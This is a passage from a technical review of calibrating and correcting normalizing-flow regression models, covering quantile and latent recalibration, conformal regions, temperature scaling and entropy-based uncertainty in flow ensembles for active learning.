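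Gopal's comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the flow. His flow is a Gaussian network followed by two extra nonlinear layers, so removing those layers leaves Gaussian regression. He tuned every model himself and ran each with 20 random seeds on eight tabular datasets. For seven of the datasets, the table gives his calibration error (the sum of squared gaps at 100 levels) and the coverage of 95% intervals. The second column gives the calibration error expected from a perfectly calibrated model on a test set of n points, which is about 16.7/n.

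| Dataset (test cases) | Perfect model | Flow | Gaussian | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (51) | 0.33 | 0.3 / 93% | 0.4 / 93% | 3.4 / 50% |
| Concrete (103) | 0.16 | 0.2 / 92% | 0.4 / 91% | 1.1 / 69% |
| Energy (77) | 0.22 | 0.4 / 96% | 0.6 / 97% | 0.6 / 97% |
| Naval (1,194) | 0.01 | 1.6 / 98% | 2.5 / 100% | 1.3 / 98% |
| Power (957) | 0.02 | 0.05 / 95% | 0.06 / 95% | 2.0 / 59% |
| Wine (160) | 0.10 | 0.24 / 90% | 0.4 / 95% | 4.3 / 36% |
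| Yacht (31) | 0.54 | 1.4 / 95% | 2.0 / 99% | 2.8 / 96% |

The flow's calibration error was lower than the Gaussian's on seven of the eight datasets and higher on Kin8nm (0.11 against 0.04). Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between seeds, and on Boston both models are about as well calibrated as the test can show. The flow's extra flexibility therefore improved calibration at most slightly on these datasets. Dropout looks far worse, but its coverage of 36% or 50% suggests that its predictions again included little or no noise.

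### Is calibration error the right target?

Gopal argues that one shouldn't judge dropout and ensembles by calibration error. When a model includes uncertainty about its weights, its errors on different test cases are related, because all the data come from the same unknown true relationship. The pooled predictions can therefore be reasonable without being calibrated on any particular test set.

His example has an unknown mean θ, which the model describes with a standard normal distribution, and targets drawn from a Gaussian with mean θ and variance 1. The pooled prediction for each target is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2. If the true θ is 0.5, only 31% of targets fall below the predicted median, and collecting more targets does not bring this share closer to 50%. The 90% intervals contain 98% of targets if θ is 0 and 63% if θ is 2. They contain 90% only on average over the model's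 distribution for θ.

The calibration error can also be zero when the model's assumptions are wrong. This happens if the targets come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, even though the model assumed that they vary around their mean with variance 1.

Gopal recommends posterior predictive checks instead. These simulate targets for the whole test set from a single ensemble member or dropout mask, as in the example of 24-hour demand, and compute the pooled prediction's calibration error on them. Repeating this many times gives the range of errors to expect if one of the members were correct. The model passes if its error on the real targets falls within that range. In one simulation, Gopal removed part of the input range from the training data. A 50-member ensemble passed the check in the missing region, but failed when he simulated each target from a separately chosen random member.

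The argument is mathematically right, but calibration error is still worth measuring. Gopal himself accepts that a low calibration error can still be a goal, just as accuracy is a goal even when noise limits it. Someone who relies on 90% intervals suffers the consequences whenever they fail, whether or not the model allowed for that possibility.

The problem also shrinks with more data. Suppose the uncertainty about θ has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, and the true value is 0.1 from the centre. The share of targets inside the 90% intervals is then within 0.1 percentage points of 90%. Gopal's objection therefore matters most for small training sets and for inputs far from the training data, and much less for a large test set that resembles the training data.

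Posterior predictive checks can also be too lenient, because a model with a lot of uncertainty about its weights will pass almost any of them. On Power, dropout's 95% intervals contained only 59% of outcomes, yet it passed the checks for both coverage and calibration error with all 20 seeds. On Wine, it passed the calibration error check every time but always failed the coverage check, so the result depends on which statistic is used. Gopal therefore recommends choosing the model with the narrowest range of simulated results among those that pass.

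A single flow has no distribution over its weights, so calibration error remains a valid test for a flow even by Gopal's argument. It is fairer to rank flows against ensembles or dropout by held-out NLL or CRPS, which score the pooled prediction directly, and to use calibration error to find what is wrong with each model.

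## Correcting a miscalibrated flow

Likelihood training recovers the true density only if the flow can represent it and has enough training data. An overfitted flow tends to map new targets too far from the centre of the base distribution, so its prediction regions are too small. If a flow is too simple, its regions can be too wide at some probability levels and too narrow at others. On a dataset of 103 concrete slump tests, Dheur and Ben Taieb measured a calibration error of 0.29, out of a maximum of 0.5, for a flow trained in the usual way.

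Most of the corrections below do not change the trained weights. They measure the errors on a calibration set, then apply the same correction to every new input. The calibration set should not include any cases used for training, and preferably none used to decide when to stop training.

### One target: quantile recalibration

Quantile recalibration, which Kuleshov and colleagues proposed in 2018, relabels the model's probability levels:

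1. For each calibration pair, compute the PIT value uᵢ = Φ(f(yᵢ; xᵢ)).
2. Let F_U(α) be the share of these values at or below α.
3. Replace the predicted cumulative probability F(y|x) with F_U(F(y|x)).

The corrected τ-quantile is the flow's original quantile at level F_U⁻¹(τ). Suppose the flow's standard deviation is half the true one. Then 95% of the PIT values fall below 0.9995, so the corrected 95% quantile is the flow's original 99.95% quantile. That point is 3.29 predicted standard deviations above the mean, which equals the correct distance of 1.645 true standard deviations.

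The corrected density is the old one multiplied by the density of the PIT values at F(y|x). In the example, this halves the density at the median and raises it in the tails. A raw count of PIT values is a step function and has no useful density, so the user has to smooth it first.

The relabelling is the same for every x, which limits what it can fix. The model in the previous section that ignored its input already had uniform PIT values, so recalibration would not change it.

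### Several targets: latent recalibration

With several targets, there is no single cumulative probability to relabel. Dheur and Ben Taieb use the length, or norm, of the latent vector instead. If the flow is right and its base is a standard Gaussian with d dimensions, this norm follows a chi distribution with d degrees of freedom. Their method, latent recalibration, stretches or shrinks the latent space until the norms match:

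1. Invert the flow on every calibration pair to get zᵢ = f(yᵢ; xᵢ), and record the norm ‖zᵢ‖.
2. Compare these norms with the chi distribution. The latent calibration error is the L1 error from the previous section, with the chi probabilities of the norms as the PIT values.
3. Fit a smooth cumulative distribution F_L to the observed norms.
4. Define the corrected radius r(ℓ) = F_L⁻¹(F_χ(ℓ)), where F_χ is the chi distribution's cumulative probability. Each radius moves to the one that contains the same share of the calibration norms.
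5. To sample, draw z from the base, rescale it to length r(‖z‖) without changing its direction, and run the flow as usual.

The rescaling is one more invertible layer, so the density stays exact. For an observed y, invert the flow, undo the rescaling to get z with norm ℓ, and compute

$$p'(y|x) = p_Z(z)\left[\left(\frac{r(\ell)}{\ell}\right)^{d-1} r'(\ell)\right]^{-1}\left|\det J_f(y;x)\right|$$

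The bracket is the factor by which the rescaling multiplies a small volume. The rescaling stretches the d − 1 directions along the sphere by r(ℓ)/ℓ and the outward direction by r′(ℓ).

In two dimensions, 90% of the norms should fall below 2.15. Suppose 90% of the calibration norms fall below 2.60 instead. The correction moves radius 2.15 to 2.60, which increases the area of the 90% latent region by 47%. The region in y grows by exactly 47% only if the flow's Jacobian determinant is constant. If the latent vectors are too spread out by the same factor at every radius, the old 90% region contained only 79% of outcomes. The correction then lowers the density at the centre by 32%, doubles it at radius 2.60, and reduces the expected negative log-likelihood by 0.08 nats.

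Because the method uses only the norm, it cannot correct errors of direction. Suppose every latent vector from real data falls in the right half of the plane, with the correct distribution of norms. The latent calibration error is zero, yet half the flow's draws land where outcomes never occur. *Validation Diagnostics for SBI algorithms based on Normalizing Flows* (2022) describes a stricter test, of whether each latent coordinate follows a normal distribution at a given x, which would reveal the missing half. For a single target, quantile recalibration is better, because the norm of a single latent coordinate is its absolute value and doesn't distinguish predictions that are too high from ones that are too low.

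#### Results on 29 tables and one image set

Dheur and Ben Taieb tested the method on 29 tabular datasets with 103 to 50,000 rows and 2 to 16 targets. They randomly split each dataset ten times, using 65% for training, 20% for validation and 15% for testing. They fitted the correction on the validation set, which saves data but loses the method's formal guarantee. The main base model was a convex potential flow, whose map is the gradient of a convex function.

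The latent calibration error fell on 28 of the 29 datasets. The NLL improved on 25 and worsened on four, by at most 0.02 nats. The table shows five of the datasets before and after the correction. The middle column shows results for highest-density regions instead of latent balls.

| Dataset (rows) | Latent calibration error | Highest-density error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slump (103) | 0.291 → 0.094 | 0.280 → 0.088 | 5.40 → 2.16 |
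| Ansur2 (1,986) | 0.019 → 0.025 | 0.023 → 0.026 | 1.77 → 1.79 |
| SCM1D (9,803) | 0.088 → 0.008 | 0.090 → 0.010 | −1.91 → −2.72 |
| Wage (10,000) | 0.077 → 0.017 | 0.071 → 0.119 | −1.25 → −1.62 |
| Blog (50,000) | 0.121 → 0.007 | 0.042 → 0.078 | −2.83 → −3.03 |

Latent calibration got worse on one dataset, Ansur2, where there was probably no miscalibration to correct. With n test cases, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected error of about 0.31/√n, which is 0.018 for the roughly 300 test cases here. The uncorrected flow scored 0.019. Fitting a correction to about 400 cases adds noise, which by the same arithmetic should raise the error to about 0.024. With a masked autoregressive flow as the base model, the error rose on Ansur2 and three other datasets, and on all four the uncorrected flow's error was again close to that expected of a perfectly calibrated model. So it makes sense to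 check whether a flow's error exceeds that level before correcting it.

The results on Wage and Blog are more worrying. The correction fixed the latent regions but made the highest-density regions worse, and the same happened to some degree on seven of the 29 datasets. Anyone who plans to use highest-density regions should therefore test them directly. The study's other method, highest-density recalibration, targets these regions by resampling the model's draws according to their density. It reduced the error on Wage to 0.013, but it produces only samples, including duplicates, and doesn't provide a density.

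In a further test, Dheur and Ben Taieb stopped training after two passes through the data, then corrected the partly trained flow. On SCM1D, its latent calibration error fell to 0.009, practically the same as for the fully trained and corrected flow, but its NLL was 20.0, nearly 23 nats worse.

The image test used TarFlow on photographs of animal faces, with 196,608 dimensions. The latent calibration error fell from 0.47 to 0.009, even though the researchers had no spare images and fitted the correction on the training set. In so many dimensions, a small scale error can cause a large calibration error, because 99% of the norms should lie between 440.7 and 446.2 and a scale error of 1% puts nearly every image outside that range. The likelihood barely changed, from 5.477 to 5.465 bits per dimension, when the test images contained the same added noise as the training images. On clean images,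 which the flow had not trained on, it improved from 4.735 to 4.344.

### Conformal regions from a flow

Conformal prediction gives up on correcting the whole density and guarantees the coverage of one region instead. CONTRA, the method of Fang and colleagues, starts with the same calibration norms. For coverage of 1 − α with n calibration cases, it takes the radius

$$\hat r = \text{the } \lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil\text{-th smallest of } \|z_1\|,\dots,\|z_n\|$$

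and predicts the image of the latent ball with that radius. With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, the radius is the 90th smallest norm.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its norm is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 norms are put in order. The case falls within the ball if its norm takes one of the first 90 places, which has a probability of 90%. This doesn't depend on the quality of the flow, so a bad flow still gets the right coverage, but with larger regions. The formal condition is exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the cases would not change their joint distribution. A 90% region needs at least nine calibration cases, and a 99% region needs at least 99.

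Dheur and Ben Taieb show that latent recalibration gives exactly the same latent regions as CONTRA if it uses the raw ranks of the norms without smoothing. Smoothing slightly weakens the guarantee but provides a density.

Fang and colleagues compared CONTRA with seven other conformal methods, each aiming for 90% coverage. Predicting river flow at four sites 48 hours ahead, all of them covered 89% to 92% of outcomes, but the volumes of their regions differed enormously:

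| Method | Volume of region |
|---|---|
| CONTRA | 59 |
| Union of balls around draws from the flow | 113 |
| CONTRA's variant for point predictors | 154 |
| Boxes (three methods) | 1,092 to 2,040 |
| Ellipsoids (two methods) | 2,610 and 5,293 |

CONTRA did worse when the outcomes formed a ring. Its regions had an average volume of 300, compared with 197 for the union of balls. The flow maps a ball to a region with no hole, so the region must either fill in the middle of the ring or leave a cut through it.

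#### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. Across calibration sets of 99 cases, the true coverage has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points around 90%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

Conformal coverage is also an average over inputs. Suppose that a flow with two targets is exactly right for half the inputs, while for the other half the latent vectors are twice as spread out as they should be. Without correction, the 90% regions contain 90% of outcomes in the first half and 44% in the second. The conformal correction sets the radius to 3.60, which raises coverage to 99.8% and 80%. The average is 90%, but coverage is too high in the first half and too low in the second. Latent recalibration has the same weakness because it also applies one correction to all inputs.

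A partial remedy is to choose a separate radius for each group of inputs. This is called Mondrian conformal prediction, and Dewolf studies it in detail. Each group then has its own coverage guarantee but needs enough calibration cases, and the guarantee still doesn't hold at every x within a group. Fang and colleagues expect CONTRA to get close to the right coverage at each x when the latent vectors are nearly independent of the input, but they leave deriving a useful bound to future work.

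#### Shifted data

If new cases come from a different distribution than the calibration cases, the ranks are no longer equally likely and the guarantee fails. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow*, propose using a flow to undo the shift. Their flow moves shifted data back to the calibration distribution instead of predicting y. It has separate branches for x and y, so it can transform a new input whose target is still unknown.

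Training minimises the Wasserstein distance between the transformed data and the calibration data. This is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. At prediction time, the first branch transforms x, conformalized quantile regression produces an interval for the transformed input, and the prediction set contains every y that the second branch maps into that interval. An increasing map of y alone proved too rigid, so the second branch also takes a random number. Identical inputs can therefore receive different prediction sets.

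The method needs labelled data from the sources of the shift. In the main experiments, each test set was a random mixture of three sources that the flow had trained on. The nine datasets included road traffic, hospital records and influenza cases. Each method was scored on the slice of inputs, containing at least a tenth of the test cases, where its coverage was furthest from 90%. The branched flow had the smallest gap of the six methods.

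The gap did not disappear, though. The basic version produced large prediction sets, and a variant that uses information about the source reduced their size. Xu and colleagues bound the coverage error in terms of the distance between the two distributions, but the bound is looser than it first appears because it contains a constant that remains even when the distance is zero. There is little reason to expect the correction to work for a shift unlike any of the training sources.

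### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects the spread with a single number T. *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) extends it from classifiers to any predictive density by raising the density to the power 1/T and rescaling it to integrate to one. The prediction widens when T is above 1 and narrows when T is below 1. For a Gaussian, this multiplies the variance by T.

For flows, "temperature" can also mean the variance of the base distribution, as in *Learned harmonic mean estimation of the Bayesian evidence with normalizing flows* (2024). This variance is easier to change because the density remains exact. Scaling it by T is equivalent to raising the density to the power 1/T for Gaussians, but not in general. For the kinked map used earlier, y = z for negative z and 3z otherwise, doubling the base variance (T = 2) leaves half the probability on each side of zero. Raising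 the density to the power ½ puts 63% on the positive side, because flattening the density shifts probability toward the wider half. With separate branches, the power version also evens out their weights, turning 90% and 10% into 75% and 25%.

A single temperature can be enough to correct a flow that is too wide or too narrow at every level. *Simulation-Based Inference for Direction Reconstruction of Ultra-High-Energy Cosmic Rays with Radio Arrays* (2025) used one to correct a masked autoregressive flow that was slightly too wide. Setting T = 0.90 brought the 68% regions closest to their nominal coverage on calibration data. On separate test data, those regions contained 71% of outcomes, with an uncertainty of ±2 percentage points.

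#### A temperature for each probability level

Medlej, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Turbulence Prediction for Seeing Using Machine Learning*, needed more than one number to correct their flow. They use the previous two hours of measurements at Maunakea in Hawaii to predict how much the atmosphere will blur a telescope's images over the next two hours, in 12 ten-minute steps. In the example they use to explain the method, the flow's 20% regions contain 32% of outcomes and its 80% regions contain only 68%. The flow is too wide near the centre and too narrow further out, so any single temperature that improved one would worsen the other.

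They therefore extended a method from *Simulation-based population inference of LISA's Galactic binaries* (2025) by letting T depend on the probability level a of the region:

$$T(a) = T_1 + T_2a + T_3a^2 + T_4a^3 + T_5a^4$$

and chose the five coefficients to bring the coverage at all levels as close as possible to its nominal value. To get corrected predictions, they resample the flow's existing draws, giving each a weight equal to its corrected density divided by its original density.

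The correction brought the flow's coverage close to nominal, but it did not do so for the study's other probabilistic model, a Gaussian process, even when the researchers tried a more flexible form of T(a). They attribute this partly to the Gaussian shape of that model's predictions, but their Gaussian process was also simple and fitted to 500 of the roughly 72,000 examples. The flow's result may be optimistic because the researchers split the examples at random. The examples are overlapping windows that start ten minutes apart, so most test windows share measurements with training windows. Putting each night entirely in the training set or the test set would have made the evaluation harder.

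#### When the spread is not the problem

A predictive distribution can have the right spread but the wrong centre. In *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), a network with Gaussian outputs infers the parameters of a simulator. Fitting a temperature on 10,000 new examples corrected the spread almost exactly, but the test log-likelihood rose only from −141.3 to −140.9. A different training procedure reached −128.4, mostly because its predictions were more accurate, so temperature scaling made up only about 3% of the difference.

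Improving calibration during training may therefore be better. *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty to the loss when the PIT values, or similar summaries of several targets, are not uniform. On six of its 18 datasets, a penalty on the individual targets reduced the calibration error from 0.06–0.11 to 0.02–0.03 without worsening predictive performance. The penalty adds no computation at prediction time, but it requires retraining, and the modeller has to decide in advance which kind of miscalibration to penalise.

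### Cost at prediction time, and use with ensembles and dropout

None of these repairs requires another backbone pass, except that the branched flow has to transform the input first.

| Repair | Extra work per input | Ensembles and dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile recalibration | One lookup per quantile or draw | Yes, using the pooled cumulative probability |
| Latent recalibration | One norm and one lookup per draw | Only if the pooled prediction is a single Gaussian, or each member is a flow |
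| Highest-density recalibration | Many draws, the density of each, then resampling | Yes, using the pooled density |
| CONTRA | One inverse run to check an outcome, many forward runs to outline the region | Yes, with a flow trained on the errors |
| Branched flow | One run for x, and a search over y | Yes, around any conformal method |
| Temperature on the base variance | One multiplication per draw | Yes for Gaussian outputs, by rescaling the standard deviation |
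| Temperature on the density | The density of each draw, then resampling | Yes, using the pooled density |

Resampling makes the effective sample smaller than the number of draws, because draws with tiny weights contribute almost nothing. For a Gaussian with 12 targets, widening with T = 1.5 makes 1,000 weighted draws equivalent to only about 180 ordinary ones. At T = 2 or above, the variance of the weights is infinite and the method fails. Narrowing loses far fewer draws, and with T = 0.8 the same 1,000 are equivalent to about 780. If a flow needs substantial widening, rescaling its latent space avoids this problem.

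For an ensemble or dropout model summarised as one Gaussian, the standardised error (y − μ)/σ serves as the latent vector, so the radial correction and the conformal radius both still apply. A mixture of Gaussians has no single latent vector and needs a method based on its cumulative probability or density. Models that return only a point prediction can use ResCONTRA, a variant of CONTRA by Fang and colleagues. It trains a small flow on the errors of any predictor, using cases the predictor did not train on, and calibrates the radius on a third set. With an ensemble, the correction should be fitted to the pooled prediction. Calibrating the members before pooling them would usually make the result too wide, because pooling adds the disagreement between members to spreads that are already large enough.

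## Adding uncertainty about the model itself

Recalibration corrects a flow's errors on average, but it doesn't identify the inputs where the flow has too little data to be reliable. In the two-branch data, examples become sparser as x grows. A flow still returns a complete density at every x, and the density doesn't show whether it is based on hundreds of examples or on two or three. Two flows trained from different random weights would give nearly the same density at x = 1 but might give completely different densities at larger x. Measuring that difference requires more than one set of weights. An alternative is to model separately how similar each input is to the training data.

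### Splitting the entropy

The variance formula for ensembles measures disagreement between the members' means. It misses disagreement about shape, so ensembles of flows usually split the entropy instead. Let w be a member picked at random from M equally weighted ones. Then

$$\underbrace{H(y|x)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{w=1}^{M} H(y|x,w)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;w|x)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

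The total uncertainty is the entropy of the pooled prediction, and the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the members' predictions. The difference between them is the mutual information between y and w, which is how much we would learn, on average, about which member produced y by seeing it. It is zero if all members predict the same density. If their densities don't overlap, it reaches its maximum of ln M, or 1.61 nats for five members, however far apart they are.

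The table applies the split to three possible two-member ensembles at x = 1 in the two-branch data.

| Members | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flows, each with both branches at 50% | 2.11 | 2.11 | 0 |
| Two Gaussians, one on each branch | 2.11 | 1.42 | 0.69 |
| Two flows that give the lower branch 50% and 90% | 2.03 | 1.93 | 0.10 |

Of the 2.11 nats, 0.69 come from not knowing the result of the coin toss. The two flows in the first row each include those 0.69 nats, so all 2.11 count as aleatoric. The two Gaussians give the same pooled density, but each covers only one branch, so the 0.69 nats count as disagreement.

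Likelihood, coverage and every other test of the pooled prediction would score these two ensembles equally. The difference matters when someone uses the epistemic part to decide where to collect more data. The pair of Gaussians would keep asking for examples at x = 1, although no amount of data there can predict the coin. The split is therefore only as good as the members' individual densities. (Gaussian members would rarely divide the branches between them anyway. Berry and Meger note that getting them to do so means changing the loss or sorting the training data by branch.)

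In the third row, the members disagree in a way that more data would settle, but the mutual information is only 0.10 nats. Mutual information is small when the members' densities overlap heavily, even if the difference between 50% and 90% would matter a great deal to a user.

### Model error inside a single flow's spread

A single flow has no disagreement term, but its spread isn't purely aleatoric. *Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance* found that flow-matching models predict too much spread when they haven't fully learned how y depends on x, even if x almost determines y. In experiments fitting several wavy functions with different amounts of smoothing, the extra variance, averaged over inputs, was usually at least about as large as the squared error of the predicted mean, and the two had a correlation of 0.85.

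This happens because a network that changes too slowly with x blends the targets of neighbouring inputs. Suppose y = sin(75x) with no noise, and the flow is too smooth to follow the waves. At every x it predicts the distribution of heights over a whole wave, with most of the probability near −1 and 1. This distribution has mean 0 and variance ½, which equals the average squared error of the mean. A Gaussian network that missed the waves would predict the same mean and variance but put most of the probability around 0. Its 75% intervals would contain only 60% of outcomes, and its 90% intervals would contain all of them. The flow's blended density has the right coverage at every level.

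The experiments gave similar results. On a noisy sum of two sine waves, the flow's coverage stayed close to nominal throughout early training, while that of a Gaussian network, dropout, a deep ensemble and a Bayesian neural network strayed from it. On three applied problems (estimating returns in reinforcement learning, predicting how cells respond to perturbations, and imitating a robot's controller), the flow's coverage on new data stayed near or above nominal until it began to overfit, then fell. The accompanying proof concerns an idealised form of smoothing and does not guarantee coverage.

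These experiments used flow matching, but a flow trained on the likelihood should blend in the same way, because the best single density for a group of inputs it can't distinguish is the average of their true densities. The blending is convenient if only intervals are needed, but the flow's output doesn't show which part of the spread would shrink with more data. The blend also consists of targets from nearby training inputs, so there is no reason to expect it to widen where there are none.

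### Ensembles of flows

Berry and Meger's ensembles have five members, defined by the fixed dropout masks described earlier, and each member trains on its own random resample of the data. They tried two designs:

- In Nflows Out, every member has its own map, a curve made of cubic pieces, and all members share one base distribution.
- In Nflows Base, all members share one map, and each has its own Gaussian base.

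Sharing the map makes the mutual information easier to compute. For a target y with latent vector z = f(y; x), every member's density contains the same Jacobian factor, and so does the pooled density. The factor cancels in their ratio:

$$\log\frac{p(y|x,w)}{p(y|x)} = \log\frac{p_Z(z|x,w)\,|\det J_f(y;x)|}{p_Z(z|x)\,|\det J_f(y;x)|} = \log\frac{p_Z(z|x,w)}{p_Z(z|x)}$$

Averaging the left side over members and their draws gives I(y; w|x), and averaging the right side gives I(z; w|x), so the two are equal. This means that an invertible map loses no information about which member produced a draw.

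Each ensemble member is Gaussian in the base space, so its entropy can be computed exactly as ½ log det(2πeΣ_w), and only the pooled entropy has to be estimated from draws. Berry and Meger used 1,000 draws per input for Nflows Base and 5,000 for Nflows Out. They scored 1,000 candidate inputs per round, and Nflows Base was faster than Nflows Out by 44 seconds per round on the two-branch data and by 161 seconds on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 targets.

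The equality holds for the mutual information but not for the entropies. To compare aleatoric uncertainty between inputs in the units of y, a user still has to add the map's average log-determinant, which requires sampling.

A shared map also limits how the members can differ. If the map sends negative z to the lower branch and positive z to the upper one, a member can raise the probability of the upper branch from 50% to 69% by moving its base mean from 0 to 0.5, but it cannot move only one branch. This restriction doesn't seem to have mattered much in the experiments below, where Nflows Base outperformed Nflows Out on three of the five problems.

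A Bayesian flow is another way to get many densities. *Know What You Don't Flow* (2026) describes a flow that learns a distribution q over its weights θ by minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[\log p_\theta(\mathcal{D})\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

where 𝒟 is the training data and p(θ) is a prior over the weights. The first term rewards fitting the data, and the second keeps the weights from becoming more certain than the data justify. Each draw of the weights gives a different density, and the entropy split applies to these densities as it does to ensemble members. This takes one training run. In regression, each draw of the weights would need a new backbone pass if the backbone's weights are uncertain too, but not if only the flow head's are. MCNF, the combination of dropout and a flow described earlier, also contains both kinds of uncertainty, but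 it pools them into one set of draws.

### Choosing new training data

The main test of these ensembles is active learning, in which a model picks which inputs to label next. Berry and Meger's two-branch results, given earlier, come from such a test, with each model choosing ten new points per round. Both flow ensembles ended far closer to the true density than a single flow, the Gaussian ensemble or dropout did.

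The flows' advantage was smaller on problems with more targets, and it depended on the amount of data. In the Wet Chicken problem, a canoe drifts towards a waterfall and returns to the start if it goes over, so its next position can have two separate likely values. Pendulum and Hopper are simulated machines whose controls received noise from a distribution with several peaks. On all three problems, the models started with 200 data points and had 300 after ten rounds and 1,200 after 100. The table gives each model's divergence from the true distribution and includes a Gaussian process for comparison.

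| Problem | Rounds | Gaussian process | Gaussian ensemble | Nflows Out | Nflows Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet Chicken | 10 | 7.61 | 7.14 | 7.83 | 7.67 |
| Wet Chicken | 100 | 7.71 | 7.55 | 6.73 | 5.93 |
| Pendulum | 10 | 24.56 | 27.29 | 27.62 | 26.07 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 24.67 | 26.04 | 23.09 | 21.93 |
| Hopper | 10 | 114.80 | 122.42 | 112.79 | 114.60 |
| Hopper | 100 | 112.27 | 118.40 | 107.74 | 108.71 |

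With 300 points, a simpler model did better than the flow ensembles on Wet Chicken and Pendulum, but the flow ensembles overtook it by round 25, when they had 450 points. They were even further behind at first on held-out log-likelihood. On Wet Chicken after ten rounds, it was −7.3 for Nflows Out and 1.2 for the Gaussian ensemble. On Hopper, the Gaussian process still had the best log-likelihood at the end, although its divergence was higher.

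A single flow can also fail badly with little data. After ten rounds on the two-branch data, with 200 examples, its average log-likelihood across ten random seeds was about −13 million. It must have given practically no density to some test targets. An ensemble of M flows protects against this because its pooled density at any target is at least 1/M of the highest density that any member gives. With five members, the ensemble's log-likelihood at a target is at most 1.61 nats below the best member's. Nflows Base had an average log-likelihood of 1.13 at the same stage.

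Each method chose its own training points, so these results depend on both how well a model fits its data and how well it chooses them. A further test on the two-branch data suggests that the choice matters. Flow ensembles learned fastest when they chose points by mutual information, followed by random choice, then by total entropy or its aleatoric part. The single flow had to use total entropy because it has no mutual information to compute. With well-chosen or even random points, it would probably have reached a lower final divergence than 1.07.

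Berry and Meger's other artificial dataset helps to show why total entropy is a poor guide. Its training inputs cluster around −4, 0 and 4, with few near −2 and 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3|cos(x/2)|. The standard deviation is greatest in the middle of a cluster, at x = 0, where it is 3, and falls to 1.62 at x = 2. The aleatoric entropy is therefore 0.62 nats higher at 0 than at 2, so total entropy would be higher at 2 only if the members' disagreement there were more than 0.62 nats. Choosing inputs by mutual information, which excludes the noise, would favour the sparse region around 2.

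A cleaner comparison would first train every model on the same points, then let each model choose points for training a common model. The study did neither. The robot problems are realistic in one respect, because the training data came from random movements and the test data from a trained controller, so the models had to predict in situations that were rare in training.

### Estimating disagreement without draws

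In *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in Regression Ensemble Models Using Pairwise-Distance Estimators*, Berry and Meger replace the draws that Nflows Base still needs with distances between pairs of members:

$$\hat I = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ln\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-D(p_i\|p_j)}\right]$$

D measures the distance between the predictions of members i and j. If all distances are zero, every exponential is 1 and the estimate is 0. If all members are far apart, only the terms with i = j remain and the estimate is ln M. These are also the smallest and largest values the true mutual information can take.

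For values in between, the estimate depends on which distance is used. The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives an upper bound on the true mutual information, and the Bhattacharyya distance, −ln ∫√(p_i p_j) dy, gives a lower bound. Nflows Base can compute both distances exactly from its Gaussian bases. For two Gaussians with means a distance Δ apart and the same standard deviation σ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is Δ²/(2σ²) and the Bhattacharyya distance is Δ²/(8σ²).

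The five members used earlier to illustrate pooling, with means of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 and each with a standard deviation of 2, have a mutual information of 0.20 nats. The Bhattacharyya version gives 0.12 and the Kullback–Leibler version gives 0.38. These errors are large when the value itself matters, but active learning only requires ranking the inputs. In the one-dimensional tests, the ranking agreed with the one from draws.

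The pairwise estimators were ten to a hundred times faster than sampling. On Hopper, sampling matched their accuracy when it used enough draws, but never exceeded it. The number of distances grows with the square of the number of ensemble members, which is no problem for five members but would be for hundreds.

The largest test was Humanoid, a simulated body with 257 targets. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the predicted next state after 100 rounds, for different ways of choosing points. The columns are for ensembles of flows (Nflows Base) and ensembles of Gaussian networks.

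| Points chosen by | Flows | Gaussians |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler estimate | 3.40 | 4.84 |
| Bhattacharyya estimate | 3.37 | 6.25 |
| Mutual information from draws | 10.71 | 10.57 |
| Random choice | 6.59 | 10.17 |

The gap between the pairwise estimators and sampling is less decisive than it looks, because sampling was so slow that it scored only 100 candidate inputs per round, while the pairwise estimators scored 10,000. It is clearer that the pairwise estimators beat random choice, which needs no scoring, and that sampling did worse than random choice. On Ant, a simulated robot with 32 targets, where sampling scored 1,000 candidates, all four methods finished between 1.01 and 1.10 with flows.

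The improvement on Humanoid also appears only in the prediction error. As the flow ensemble gained data, its held-out log-likelihood fell from −201 after ten rounds to −250 after 100 with the Bhattacharyya estimate, and almost as much with random choice. Berry and Meger attribute this to rounding, since a density in 257 dimensions can be too small for the computer to store. Adding the members' densities on a log scale normally avoids this problem, so it is unclear whether the predicted distributions improved.

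### Inputs far from the training data

The density p(y|x) from a conditional flow does not indicate whether the input x is unfamiliar. Its integral over y is one for every x. When x is unlike the training data, the network extrapolates, and the density may be wide or narrow.

An ensemble does better if its members extrapolate differently. Most networks use ReLU units, which make the output a piecewise linear function of the input. Far enough from the data, each member's predicted mean follows a straight line in any given direction, and two members' lines usually have different slopes, so they drift apart. But the members may agree just outside the training data, where users are more likely to need a warning. Mutual information also depends on the distance between members relative to their spread, so it can stay low if the predicted spreads grow too. In Berry and Meger's one-dimensional tests,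 the flow ensembles' disagreement rose wherever training examples were scarce. Dropout showed this pattern least clearly on the two-branch data, which they attribute to using only 20 of its huge number of masks.

Unconditional flows, trained on images without a target, assign a density p(x) to each image. *Natural Posterior Network* cites several studies which found these densities unreliable for recognising unfamiliar images. A regression flow never computes p(x), so this finding doesn't apply to its predictions of y. However, it does mean that a separate flow over the raw inputs would be a poor way to detect unfamiliar ones.

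#### Natural Posterior Networks

A Natural Posterior Network avoids raw inputs by fitting a flow to the backbone's features, and it needs only one forward pass:

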